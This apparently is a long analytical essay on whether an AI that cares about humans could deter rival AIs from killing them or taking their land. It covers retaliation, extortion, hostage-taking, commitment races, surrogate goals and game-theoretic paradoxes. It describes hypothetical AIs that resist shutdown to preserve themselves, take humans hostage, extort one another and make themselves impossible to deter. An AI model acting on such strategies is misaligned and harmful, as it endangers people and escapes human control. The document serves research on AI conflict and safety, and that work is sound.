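Clearer evidence can make attacks more likely even with a single attacker. In another example, an attack usually sets off an alarm, but the alarm sometimes goes off without one. The defender then improves its sensors so that some attacks leave certain proof. An alarm without proof is now more likely to be false, so the defender retaliates less often after one, and the probability of an attack rises from 25% to 33%. Other improvements always help, including reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks when the culprit is unmistakable. The protector should therefore be wary of sensors that detect more attacks without identifying the attacker.

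Advance commitment strengthens deterrence in the model. A defender that decides only after an attack considers whether that particular punishment is worthwhile, while one that commits beforehand also counts the attacks its policy will prevent. With commitment, every attacker attacks less often or just as often as before. But the best policy can punish less often after weak evidence. In a third example, commitment raises the defender's rate of retaliation after strong evidence from one half to three quarters, and lowers it after weak evidence from one half to zero. A protector with a policy like this would knowingly let some attacks go unpunished, and a rival that understood the policy could look for methods that leave only weak evidence.

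However, large attacks are easier to detect, because they have more steps that could leave a trace and the defender needs to find only one. If each step has an independent 1% chance of leaving a trace, an attack with ten steps leaves at least one about 10% of the time, and an attack with 300 steps about 95% of the time. Killing all humans would presumably take many steps, and the protector would have few suspects if only four rivals were capable of it. That makes secret extermination less plausible than an anonymous cyberattack. But a trace may not identify the attacker, or may turn up too late to save anyone. Detection also offers little protection against salami tactics, because each small step leaves fewer traces.

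The protector could threaten to punish all four rivals for any attack it couldn't trace, which would give each rival a reason to watch the others. But the protector might have to fight four equals at once, and a rival racing the other three might accept a punishment that held all four back equally. A shield avoids the problem because the protector can use it to destroy the attacking machines without knowing who sent them.

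### Rivals that might ignore any threat

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a November 2025 paper by three authors affiliated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, also doubts that anyone could deter an AI outside human control. It points out that deterrence needs an adversary that notices threats, weighs costs and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. But an AI that tries to preserve itself has a reason to do all three when another AI is strong enough to carry out the threat.

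Copying itself would protect such an AI's program better than it would protect its machines. If an AI runs on a thousand computing centres and the protector destroys a hundred of them, its code may survive, but it has lost a tenth of its computing power. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips will then make fewer of them, unless it has spare machines that the protector can't reach.

Some goal-directed AIs would be very hard to deter. An AI that cares only about finishing a task by tomorrow loses nothing if the protector destroys its power plants next week. One that hates humans, or wants the Earth more than anything else, may gain more from an attack than the protector can take away.

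An AI that is already losing may also take the risk. Suppose again that the winner of a race takes everything, and that clearing the farmland would add two percentage points to a rival's chance of winning. A rival with a 20% chance will hold back as long as it thinks the protector is more than about 9% likely to destroy it in return. A rival with a 1% chance will hold back only if it thinks this is more than 67% likely.

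A rival with plenty to lose might deliberately make itself impossible to deter. Schelling pointed out in his essay on bargaining that people can protect themselves from threats by seeming unable to understand them or too stubborn to heed them. Real ignorance or stubbornness may work better, because it is more convincing. A rival could hand its building programme to a simple system that cannot process threats, hoping the protector would see no point in making one. This works only if the rival does it before the protector commits itself to retaliating. If both have committed themselves, the building programme goes ahead, the protector retaliates and the humans die anyway.

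The Los Alamos paper recommends preparing for a rogue AI with close monitoring, greater secrecy about how people detect and counter malicious AI, and response teams that already have resources. Like a shield, these measures do not depend on the AI fearing punishment. But a full shield against an equally powerful AI would take five times what a protector that cares only slightly about humans is willing to give.

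## The view that threats would put humans in more danger

Others can coerce an AI that cares about humans by threatening those humans, which wouldn't work on an indifferent AI. Christiano made this point in a 2019 post on whether humans with trustworthy AIs could compete with AIs that want only resources. Humans are fragile because they need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas an AI that wants only power plants and computers can spread them out and rebuild them. If the protector relies on retaliation instead of defense, nothing physically prevents a rival from harming the people it threatens.

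### Humans as hostages

The land and sunlight that humans use may be worth only a billionth of the rival's resources. But the protector would give up a thousandth of its own resources for humans. If the two AIs have equal resources, the rival could demand a ransom worth up to a million times as much as the land and sunlight.

Extortion could raise G, the rival's gain from harming humans. A rival can't collect a ransom for hostages it has killed, but it may have to hurt someone before its threats are believed. Suppose the ransom is worth a thousandth of the rival's resources, and destroying one region's harvest makes the protector ten percentage points more likely to pay it. Destroying the harvest then gains the rival a ten-thousandth of its resources on average, which is 100,000 times the value of the land. A 1% chance of losing a millionth of its resources was ample to deter the rival when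 it wanted only land, but is now 10,000 times too weak. A protector that cared more about humans would be more willing to fight for them, but its rivals could also demand a larger ransom.

Being much stronger than the hostage-taker may not help. In another of Christiano's examples, a minority with 1% of the world's resources threatens destruction unless it gets an even split. If the threat is to destroy everything, the minority risks its 1% to gain another 49%. The majority keeps 50% if it agrees, but loses its whole 99% if it refuses and the threat is real. It therefore does better to agree if it thinks the threat is at least about 50% likely to be real. Making the same threat in return would hardly help, because the majority has far more to lose. In the same way, a small rival able to kill humans could hold them hostage against a much larger protector.

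A protector that cares about humans gives rivals a reason to take them hostage, whether or not it makes threats. Threatening to punish hostage-taking may even reduce this danger. But a threat leaves humans within rivals' reach, while a good shield would keep them out of reach, and it shows every rival that the protector values humans enough to fight for them.

### Binding threats and the rush to make them

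A protector's threat to retaliate is more believable if it can bind itself to carry it out, but a rival could use the same means for extortion. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that the ability to make believable commitments may also bring the ability to make believable threats. Their example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It works better if the attacker can guarantee to restore the files afterwards. Similarly, a protector has little reason to give in to a rival holding humans hostage if it expects the rival to kill them anyway or make further demands later. A reliable commitment device would let the rival guarantee that it will do neither.

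If commitments are easy to make, AIs may hurry to make them. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent usually gives in to a believable threat, and it makes threats whenever it expects the other side to give in. Whoever commits first therefore has a large advantage, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel while the other driver is watching. The order in time matters less than which agent learns of the other's commitment before deciding.

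The protector might commit to never paying a ransom, while the rival commits to killing its hostages unless it is paid. Either commitment could work if the other AI heard of it in time. If neither AI hears in time, the hostages die and nobody gains. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, describes a similar accident in a 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both lock in the demand before they find out, so their successors together demand 120% of the resource.

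Even purely defensive commitments can clash. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each decide to resist bullying and punish it heavily, but they disagree about what counts as bullying because they use different formulas for a fair split. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war. The protector and the rival could easily have the same kind of disagreement, since the protector would see its threat as defending innocent people, while the rival might think it was being bullied out of land it had as much right to as anyone.

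Kokotajlo does not think disastrous commitments are the default outcome, and calls the post's claims strong but weakly held. But people rarely make such commitments partly because they can't, whereas an AI might only have to change its code. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but rejects some common reasons for expecting this. War may leave both sides worse off, yet an AI that is unsure about its opponent can still think the risk is worth taking. Commitments with sensible exceptions would prevent some blunders, but each AI would still have a reason to make its decisions depend less on what the other does.

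### Refusing to give in

A protector that never pays ransoms gives rivals less reason to take hostages. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes how it could make this policy believable by announcing it publicly, so that giving in later would damage its credibility. Hammond and colleagues observe that a state which refuses to negotiate with terrorists may sacrifice some lives but save more over the long term. That reasoning suits a state whose citizens cannot all be taken hostage at once. If a rival threatens every human and the protector refuses to pay, the rival may kill everyone, leaving no one for the policy to save later.

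The rival can also refuse to give in to threats. *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a LessWrong post, recommends a milder version of this policy. In its example, two players must split $10, and the first offers the second only $4. The second accepts with a probability slightly below five sixths. The first player keeps $6 if the offer is accepted, so on average it gets slightly less than the $5 it would have got from a fair offer, but the players still usually reach a deal. The post recommends treating threats the same way, by giving in just rarely enough that the threatener would have done better not to make them.

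Suppose the rival applies this policy to the protector. If the rival backs down, the protector gains the survival of humans, which it values as much as a thousandth of its resources. If the rival goes ahead, the protector spends resources on retaliation and saves nobody. When retaliation means a war that uses up a tenth of the protector's resources, the rival can back down about 99% of the time and the threat still won't be worth making. When it means destroying a few power plants, which uses up one millionth of those resources, the rival has to go ahead about 99.9% of the time to keep the threat from being worthwhile. Such a rival would almost always defy threats of the small punishments that make deterrence look attractive.

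Defiance hurts the rival too if it loses more from the punishment than it gains from the land. A policy of defiance makes sense only if it persuades protectors to stop making threats, and a protector that has already bound itself to retaliate will not stop. One participant in the discussion under the post nevertheless argues that a threat of punishment made only as a deterrent "won't work on smarter agents". Another replies that the two sides have the same problem. Whatever the other side does, the target would like to ignore threats so that nobody bothers to make them, and the threatener would like to carry them out so that everybody gives in. The logic alone doesn't favour either side, though other considerations, such as cooperation among targets, may.

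I find the second commenter's argument more convincing, and it leaves the protector in an awkward position.

If powerful AIs generally ignore threats, humans are fairly safe from extortion, but the protector cannot deter a rival that wants humans' land. If AIs generally heed threats, the protector can deter its rivals, but those rivals can also extort resources from the protector.

### Can deterrence be told apart from extortion?

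The protector would be better off if AIs heeded deterrent threats and ignored extortion, but the AIs would first have to agree on how to tell the two apart. Stuart Armstrong's post *extortion and trade negotiations* sets out conditions for extortion. The extorter does best if the victim surrenders, but the victim would rather the extorter had never made the threat. Carrying out the threat would leave both of them worse off than if nobody had made it.

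The protector's threat can meet all of these conditions. If the default is that the rival takes the farmland, the protector gains when the rival gives in, the rival loses by giving in, and retaliation hurts both. But if the default is that humans keep their farmland, a rival that holds back gives up nothing it was entitled to, and the protector is only enforcing the existing arrangement.

Armstrong's examples show how hard it is to agree on a default. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be no nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviets thought countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Armstrong also points out that extortion can aim at fair treatment, and that many civil rights boycotts would count as extortion on some views of the default. So a rival that doesn't share the protector's good intentions could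 still see its threats as extortion.

Schelling suggested a different distinction. In a passage quoted in *Thomas C. Schelling's “Strategy of Conflict”*, a review of the book, he compares blocking a road with a parked car to threatening to ram a car already blocking it. The parked driver's threat is passive because the other driver decides whether to collide. Deterrence is similar, since the rival can comply by doing nothing. But a rival could also make a passive threat by surrounding the farmland with machines and demanding only that the protector stay away.

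A more useful test is whether the threatener would do the same thing if it knew the other side would never give in. A bank passes this test because it wants its money back, so it will repossess a house from a borrower who stops paying, even one who ignores threats on principle. A shield also passes, because the protector would use it to stop an attack whatever the rival believed. Retaliation that serves only to deter fails, and so does most extortion.

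In the case of retaliation, an agreed default may be the best available substitute. Armstrong argues that having a known default matters more than having the right one, because everyone can adjust to it. If the five AIs agreed on a date after which humans would keep whatever they held, they could treat threats to enforce that rule differently from demands for ransom. But the rivals would have to accept the rule before any of them wanted the land badly.

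### What retaliation could do to humans

Retaliation could kill people who had survived the rival's attack. If the protector bombed power plants on the survivors' continent, smoke or radioactive fallout could ruin crops while leaving most of the rival's machines working. The rival might also attack the survivors to make the protector stop. An all-or-nothing threat adds to this danger because, if the protector would destroy the rival for killing a thousand people, a rival that had already killed a thousand would have nothing to lose by killing the rest.

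A false alarm could start a war. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Perimeter, an automated Soviet system often called Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Once triggered, it would have left little chance to call off the launch. They also describe an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it, but they relied on it and did not intervene.

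Suppose the protector checks the farmland every hour, and one check in a million wrongly sets off retaliation. A century has about 876,000 hours, so the chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 58%. Defences make mistakes too, as the 2003 case shows, but a mistaken shot from a shield is less likely to start a war than a deliberate strike on another AI's computing centres. If all five AIs had automatic retaliation, one AI's error might set off the other four. Hammond and colleagues warn that commitments could cascade through a network in this way.

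*Perfect Deterrence Theory* notes that theorists who think nuclear states are unlikely to choose war rationally see accidental war as the gravest threat to peace. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy publication, argues that faster events and shorter decision times create new ways for nuclear escalation to happen by accident. The protector could reduce the risk by waiting to confirm an attack before retaliating, and it would lose little by waiting if its weapons could survive the delay. But Hammond and colleagues point out that some commitments may be believable only to the extent that no human can intervene.

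### Limiting the damage

The protector could reduce the danger by aiming only at machines far from people, such as solar collectors in orbit. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes sabotage that also targets assets. Keeping punishments in proportion to the harm would help too. If the protector punished a rival by mistake, it might destroy a few power plants, which it could then replace and apologize for. A rival that had killed some people would also still have most of its property to lose, so it would have a reason to spare everyone else.

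These limits address much of the worry about false alarms, but they are less useful against hostage-taking. If a rival with a million power plants expects a ransom worth a thousandth of its resources and thinks punishment is 50% likely, the protector must threaten more than 2,000 of the plants to deter it. The rival could also respond to the loss of its machines by attacking humans, who are easier to hurt.

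Another proposal is to redirect extortion threats toward something that doesn't matter. Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines an agent that adds a pointless goal, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If the protector cared about this as much as about human survival, a rival could demand a ransom by threatening to make the sphere. The protector might still lose resources by paying. But if it refused and the rival carried out the threat, the humans would be unharmed.

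The rival must believe that the protector has the new goal, and must find the sphere at least as attractive a target as the humans. Baumann explains why both are difficult in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. People usually infer an agent's values from its actions, so a protector will look insincere if it devotes no resources to preventing platinum spheres. But devoting a lot to this would leave less for humans. The rival may also have private reasons to find humans the easier target. The protector could make the sphere more tempting to threaten, but this would expose the protector to more extortion.

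In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could treat a surrogate threat like an ordinary one. In one example, someone threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless it leaves the local market. The surrogate threat is to burn the $100 instead. Across 101 scenarios, just telling the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Extra training worked much better, and so did a three-step method in which a model detected the surrogate threat, translated it into an ordinary one and then responded to the translation in a separate context.

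The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for extra training. The experiments used older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and simple choices between giving in and refusing. The results show that an agent can respond in the required way, but the experiments didn't test whether a threatener would believe that it would and switch targets.

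The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. It also gives the example of an AI that needs human approval to change its values. If a war between AIs wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal.

Surrogate goals deflect only threats, so they would not protect humans from a rival that wanted to build on their farmland. But rivals could also adopt surrogate goals, such as preventing the creation of platinum spheres. The protector could then threaten to make spheres if a rival harmed humans, and the rival would take this as seriously as a threat to its power plants. If the rival attacked anyway, the protector would make the spheres and the AIs would avoid a war, but the humans would still be dead.

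## Would the protector retaliate once the harm is done?

A game with two moves shows why the rival might expect no retaliation. The rival first chooses whether to attack the humans. If it attacks, all the humans die, and the protector then chooses whether to retaliate. The two AIs are of equal size, and the table counts gains and losses in billionths of one AI's resources. The humans' land is worth 1 to the rival. The protector values human survival at a thousandth of its resources, or 1,000,000. Retaliation destroys property worth 1,000 to the rival and uses up 1,000 of the protector's resources.

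| What happens | Rival | Protector |
|---|---|---|
| Rival leaves humans alone | 0 | 0 |
| Rival attacks, protector does nothing | +1 | −1,000,000 |
| Rival attacks, protector retaliates | −999 | −1,001,000 |

Once the humans are dead, the protector has already lost 1,000,000 and would lose another 1,000 by retaliating, so it does better to do nothing. The rival can work this out in advance, so p is zero and the rival attacks. A threat to destroy everything the rival owns would also fail, because p × L is zero however large L is. Caring more about humans wouldn't help the protector either, since that only makes the first loss bigger.

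In another possible outcome of the game, the rival believes the threat and holds back, so the protector doesn't have to carry it out. Neither AI would then have a reason to change its plan, which makes this outcome a Nash equilibrium in game theory. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, the economists Kreps and Wilson (1982) discuss the same two outcomes in a game between firms. They find the peaceful one less plausible because it depends on expecting the threatener to act irrationally if challenged.

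The argument assumes that the protector only loses by retaliating. If it could gain more than it lost by seizing the rival's computing centres, it would retaliate willingly. But it would then have a reason to seize them whether or not the rival harmed the humans, so the rival would gain nothing by sparing the humans.

The argument also works only if the rival is almost certain that the protector won't retaliate. Since the rival gains 1 and risks 1,000, it will hold back if it thinks retaliation is more than 0.1% likely.

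### Protecting the people who are left

An attack may leave survivors, and retaliation could then protect them. Suppose humans live in ten regions of equal value, and the rival gets one chance to attack each region in turn. If it destroys the first, the other nine are still worth 900,000 to the protector, so giving up 1,000 to save them seems worthwhile.

The economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that this reasoning can fail. In his example, a chain store has branches in several towns, and a different competitor considers opening a shop in each one. The chain could start a ruinous price war against the first newcomer to frighten off the others. But in the last town there are no later competitors to frighten, so the chain won't start a price war there. Everyone knows this, so a price war in the second-to-last town wouldn't deter the last competitor, and the chain won't start one there either.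 The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first. By this logic, the protector wouldn't retaliate even for the first of ten thousand regions.

This unravelling, known as the chain-store paradox, requires a last round that everybody can foresee. If another attack is always possible, the protector always has something left to protect. Suppose the rival would stop attacking if punished, but would otherwise attack at every opportunity. If 100,000 is at stake each time and punishing uses up 1,000, the protector gains by punishing as long as another opportunity is more than about 1% likely. But this is only one possible outcome, because a rival that never expects punishment might treat each punishment as an exception and keep attacking. There may also be a foreseeable last round, for example if everyone can predict when the rival will become too strong to punish.

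Kreps and Wilson proposed a different solution. They assumed that the competitors see a small chance that the chain store prefers fighting, perhaps because its owner enjoys being tough. This gives an ordinary chain store a reason to act tough, since failing to fight even once would reveal that it is ordinary. In their model, a competitor stays out if it thinks the chance of facing a tough store is greater than bⁿ, where n is the number of towns left, including its own, and b is its gain from entering if the store doesn't fight, divided by how much a fight would reduce its payoff.

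In this report's notation, b is G/L, so the protector deters the rival if the rival thinks the chance that the protector is a committed punisher is greater than (G/L)ⁿ. With one round left, this is the earlier condition that pL must exceed G. With more rounds left, the required chance falls quickly.

| Rival's gain as a share of its possible loss | 1 round left | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 10 rounds |
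|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | One in ten billion |
| One half | 50% | 25% | 6.25% | 0.1% |
| Nine tenths | 90% | 81% | 66% | 35% |

Kreps and Wilson work through a case in which the gain is half the possible loss and there is a 10% chance that the protector is committed to retaliating. With four regions left, 10% is above the threshold of 6.25%, so the rival holds back. With three left, the threshold is 12.5%, so the rival attacks. A protector that is not committed then retaliates one time in three, so the rival faces retaliation 40% of the time overall. If the protector retaliates, the rival raises its estimate that the protector is committed from 10% to 25%. That equals the threshold with two regions left, so the rival is indifferent between attacking and holding back. If the protector does nothing, the rival knows that it isn't committed and can take the remaining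 regions safely.

Kreps and Wilson point out that a starting doubt of one in a thousand is enough if more than ten rounds remain. With no doubt, the threat fails in every round, even if there are a million of them. They also credit the economist Paul Milgrom with observing that the doubt can be about what others know. All four rivals might know that the protector has no wish to punish, but each might be unsure whether the other three know it. The protector could then retaliate against one rival so that the others still think it might want to punish, and each rival would have to allow for that.

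Reputation can also make conflict worse. When Kreps and Wilson give the competitor a reputation to protect too, the two sides play a game of chicken. Each keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in, even if both will almost certainly lose in the short run. A rival that wanted to be known for ignoring threats might keep attacking humans after the protector had begun to punish it.

The rival can also avoid the repeated game by attacking every region at once. Suppose again that four regions are left, the chance of a committed punisher is 10%, and the rival's gain is half of its possible loss. The rival won't attack just one region, because the protector would probably retaliate to save the other three. But if the rival destroys all four together, there is only one round, and the threshold for deterrence rises to 50%, so it attacks. A protector that relies on its reputation may therefore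 deter small attacks but fail to deter one that kills everyone.

### Retaliation that nobody can call off

The protector could make retaliation automatic. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, imagined an extreme version in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His "doomsday machine" was a computer that would destroy all human life if it detected a nuclear attack above a certain size. Nobody would have to choose to retaliate, so it wouldn't matter that retaliating was pointless. Kahn described the machine partly to criticize the idea, since nobody could control it after an error. The protector's machine could do much less, such as destroying a thousand of the rival's power plants if sensors showed that the farmland had gone.

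The machine can deter the rival only if the rival knows about it before attacking. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine and plans to announce it the following Monday. A rogue American general orders an attack before then, and the machine destroys the world without having deterred anyone.

AI systems might be able to show one another their own programs. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player hands over a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. One example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners decide separately whether to inform on each other. In one version, each serves two years if both stay silent and three if both inform. If only one informs, that prisoner serves one year and the other serves four. Each serves less time by informing,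 whatever the other does. But a player can hand over a program that stays silent if the other program is an exact copy of it, and informs otherwise. If both players hand over this program, both stay silent, and neither can gain by switching to a different one.

An agreement that depends on exact copies is fragile, because changing a single character would break it. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a more flexible program called FairBot, which researchers at their institute presented in 2014. FairBot cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

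A disclosed program could support a threat in much the same way. The protector would show its rival the code that destroys a thousand power plants after any attack on humans, and the rival could check what it does. In Tennenholtz's games, players can't interfere after they hand over their programs, but the protector would still exist after an attack and would still prefer not to retaliate. So the rival would also have to check that the code controls the weapons, that no other program can override it, and that it would still run if the protector changed its mind.

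Yudkowsky and Soares think humans could never check an AI's promise this well. If an AI says it has bound itself, people can't tell whether it has done so, is lying, or is mistaken about what it will do later. An AI might even keep its promises only to those who can tell a real promise from a false one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect two superintelligences to be better at checking each other's promises, because each might understand how the other makes decisions. They also suggest that two such AIs could build a third that both trust, and hand over power to it in small steps. The third AI could control the retaliatory weapons. But the rival would have to help build a system meant to punish it, which it might do only as part of a wider bargain.

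To prove that nothing can stop the machine, the protector may have to reveal its sensors, communications and launch sites, and the rival could use that knowledge to disable them. The protector might show the code and hide the weapons, but the rival would then have to trust that the weapons work, and might infer from the secrecy that something is wrong with them.

Small errors in what the rival sees could matter too. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, changed Kreps and Wilson's model so that the chain store has a small chance of being able to bind itself to a plan, and competitors occasionally see that plan incorrectly. A store that can't bind itself announces the same plan as one that can, so competitors learn nothing from the announcement. In the last town, the chance of facing a store that is bound is too small to keep the competitor out.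 A store that foresees this has no reason to bind itself to a useless price war there. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier town, so Selten's paradox returns in full, with competitors entering every town and the store never fighting them.

This result is less damaging to the protector than it looks, because Adolph and Wolfstetter assume that the chance of a bound store is too small to deter anyone in a single round. If the rival stands to gain 1 and lose 1,000, a 1% chance is ten times what is needed to deter it. They also rule out commitments to retaliate at random, which they acknowledge can preserve deterrence in a related model. The result is a bigger problem in a race, where the rival needs much stronger evidence to be deterred.

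Self-modification is harder to deal with, because a commitment has to survive every later version of the protector, and an AI that is improving itself may have many. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a promise made at the age of four, which most adults don't feel bound to keep. A smarter successor might decide that the commitment was foolish. The rival could wait for the next upgrade, then attack if it thought the new version could switch the machine off. To prevent this, the protector would need a machine that its successors couldn't change, but then they couldn't repair it if it malfunctioned.

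### Whether a rational threat makes retaliation rational

If it was rational for the protector to threaten retaliation, it may also be rational to retaliate. Philosophers argued about this in the 1970s and 1980s when writing about nuclear weapons. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because spies would probably discover a bluff. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. He argues that the nation would be right to form the intention, since this would very likely prevent a catastrophe, but wrong to act on it.

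Kavka argues that a rational and morally good agent cannot form the intention to retaliate. Intending to do something requires being disposed to do it for reasons one accepts, not just hoping to be believed. An agent that knows it will have conclusive reasons against retaliating can still pledge to do it, but the pledge isn't a rational intention. Kavka calls such an agent a captive "in the prison of his own virtue", because it could form the intention only by becoming less rational or less good.

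The protector faces a milder form of Kavka's moral paradox if its targets are empty power plants, because destroying them need not be wrong. But retaliation would still be wasteful, and a rational agent has the same trouble intending to waste something as a good agent has intending to do wrong. If retaliation would also poison the last survivors' crops, the moral paradox applies in full.

The philosopher David Gauthier took the opposite view in a 1984 article. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) reconstructs his argument as follows. Intending to retaliate serves the agent's aims because it deters attacks, so the intention is rational. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational. Retaliation must therefore be rational too, even though it does no good once the attack has happened. On this view, a rational agent chooses the best policy and then acts on it, even if a different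 action would be better at that moment.

Kavka's toxin puzzle tests the same idea without any threats. A rich scholar who is very good at reading intentions will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. By morning you will either have been paid or not, so you will have no reason to drink. If you know this tonight, it is hard to see how you could form the intention. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, replies that for a million dollars it would be rational to spend the night strapped to a couch beneath a timer that poured the toxin into your mouth. If so, he argues, it must also be rational to decide to drink and spare yourself the night on the couch.

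MacIntosh observes that the argument seems to reason from "it would benefit you if retaliation were rational" to "retaliation is rational", which doesn't follow. He gives more weight to an objection by the philosopher Mark Vorobej. The protector's best policy before an attack is to retaliate if one happens, but its best policy afterward is not to retaliate. If a rational agent should have whatever policy is best, the protector should drop the policy of retaliating as soon as the attack has happened. The rival knows this, so the policy wouldn't deter it from attacking.

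Gauthier argues that the protector allowed for the possibility of failure when it chose the policy, so considering the failure again afterwards counts it twice. MacIntosh disagrees because deterrence was still possible when the protector chose the policy, but after the attack it isn't, and retaliation would only add to the damage. Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) lists Kavka and David Lewis among those who think the case for making a threat is logically independent of the case for carrying it out. Lewis's *Devil's Bargains* (1984) states the puzzle in moral terms: it seems that forming the intention to retaliate may be right, although fulfilling it would be wrong. Dworkin sides with Gauthier and thinks that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

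Gauthier later gave up much of his position. In a 1994 article, he compared two bargains between farmers. In one, a farmer gets help with his harvest by promising to help his neighbour a week later. When he keeps the promise, he is still better off than if he had never made it. In the other, two farmers maintain a lane together, and one threatens to stop if the other does. If the neighbour stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the farmer with a ruined lane, which is worse for him than maintaining it alone. Gauthier concluded that keeping a promise can be rational because making and keeping it leaves the person better off overall, whereas making a single threat that fails and then carrying it out does not.

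He made an exception for policies. A firm that always retaliates against price cuts may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. But the exception doesn't cover what he called apocalyptic threats, where carrying them out would wipe out everything the policy had gained. A rational agent couldn't sincerely make such a threat, however unlikely it was to fail.

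Gauthier's revised view supports a small punishment. Suppose each year of human survival is worth 10,000 to the protector, and the rival would have attacked at once without the threat. If the threat holds for ten years and then fails, the protector has gained 100,000. Destroying a thousand power plants uses up 1,000, which the protector gains back if the threat holds for about five weeks. The policy as a whole has therefore left the protector better off, and on this view it should retaliate even though everyone is dead. A war that used up a tenth of the protector's resources would use up 100,000,000, a hundred times the value it places on human survival. Threatening such a war would be an apocalyptic threat, which the protector couldn't sincerely make.

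Even this depends on how the protector actually makes decisions. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour say that Gauthier's original reasoning makes sense only when earlier commitments guarantee that the threats will be carried out. An AI could perhaps be built to reason as Gauthier recommends, but its rivals would still have to find out that it did, and they couldn't learn that from philosophy.

### Wanting to punish

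MacIntosh proposes that the protector should change its preferences. If preferring to retaliate would serve its present aims better, it is rational for the protector to acquire that preference, and after an attack it would then want most to retaliate. Kavka allows in his later book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* that a vengeful agent, one that wants to punish serious wrongs at any cost, can form the intention to retaliate even though a rational and good agent cannot.

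People may already work this way. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as anger serve as commitments. In one of his examples, a thief considers stealing a $200 briefcase from a man who would lose $300 in earnings by going to court. The thief could safely steal from an owner who cared only about money, but if the owner is known to get angry enough to go to court anyway, the thief leaves the briefcase alone and the owner never has to sue. Frank thought this works because emotions often show in people's faces and voices, which makes them hard to fake.

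In the opening game, the protector needs only a mild desire for punishment. It will retaliate if it values punishing the rival at more than 1,000, which is a millionth of its resources and a thousandth of the value it places on human survival. If retaliating meant a war that used up a tenth of its resources, it would have to value punishment a hundred times more than it had valued human survival. Few people feel that way about the murder of strangers, though some do when the victims are their own children.

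Yudkowsky and Soares discuss honour, which resembles a motive to retaliate after the harm is done because it makes people do things that no longer benefit them. They think humans evolved honour as a shortcut. People benefit from keeping promises mostly through their reputation, but a general dislike of cheating evolved more easily than a tendency to cheat only when it was safe. An AI trained in a different way would probably learn a different shortcut, or learn to calculate when its reputation was at stake. Even humans don't always act honourably, as when some Europeans broke their treaties with Native Americans once the tribes were too weak to resist.

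The same reasoning applies to revenge, which also often does the avenger more harm than good. If revenge in humans is an accident of evolution, we have little reason to expect it in an AI. But Yudkowsky and Soares also think an AI would be unlikely to care about humans, and the protector does. Whatever led it to care might also have given it a sense of justice, especially if it learned its values from people, whose ideas about helping victims and punishing wrongdoers are closely connected. Or it might care only about welfare and see no value in destroying power plants once the people it protected are dead. Nobody knows how often an AI that cares about people would also want to punish those who harm them.

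An AI would also have to keep its desire for revenge after the attack. If it adopted the desire only to deter, Vorobej's objection applies again, because the AI has good reason to delete the desire once deterrence fails. An AI that wants punishment for its own sake would not want to delete the desire, because the rival would then escape punishment. A motive the AI has always had, or one it can't edit, is therefore more convincing than one it adopted recently.

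A rival's ability to read the protector's mind could weaken or strengthen deterrence. If the protector has no wish to punish, doubt helps it, because a 1% chance that it does may be enough to hold the rival back. A rival that could read the protector's mind would know it could attack safely. If the protector really was vengeful, reading its mind would remove the rival's doubt, and the threat could then deter even a rival with a great deal to gain. A protector should therefore want to be understood if it means its threat and stay hard to read if it is bluffing, though rivals might draw conclusions from which it chose.

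### Several protectors

Suppose four of the five AIs care about humans and only the fifth wants the farmland. Together, the four have far more weapons than the fifth, but each would rather leave the punishing to another.

Adding protectors makes punishment less likely if they can't agree on who should act. Suppose an attack has left survivors, and punishing the rival would be worth 1,500 to each caring AI because of the people it would save. One AI can do it alone by using up resources it values at 1,000. A single protector would act. With two, each would prefer that the other act, and if they can't coordinate, each may decide at random. In the equilibrium of this game, called the volunteer's dilemma, each acts a third of the time, and nobody acts 44% of the time. The chance that nobody acts rises to 54% with three protectors and 58% with four.

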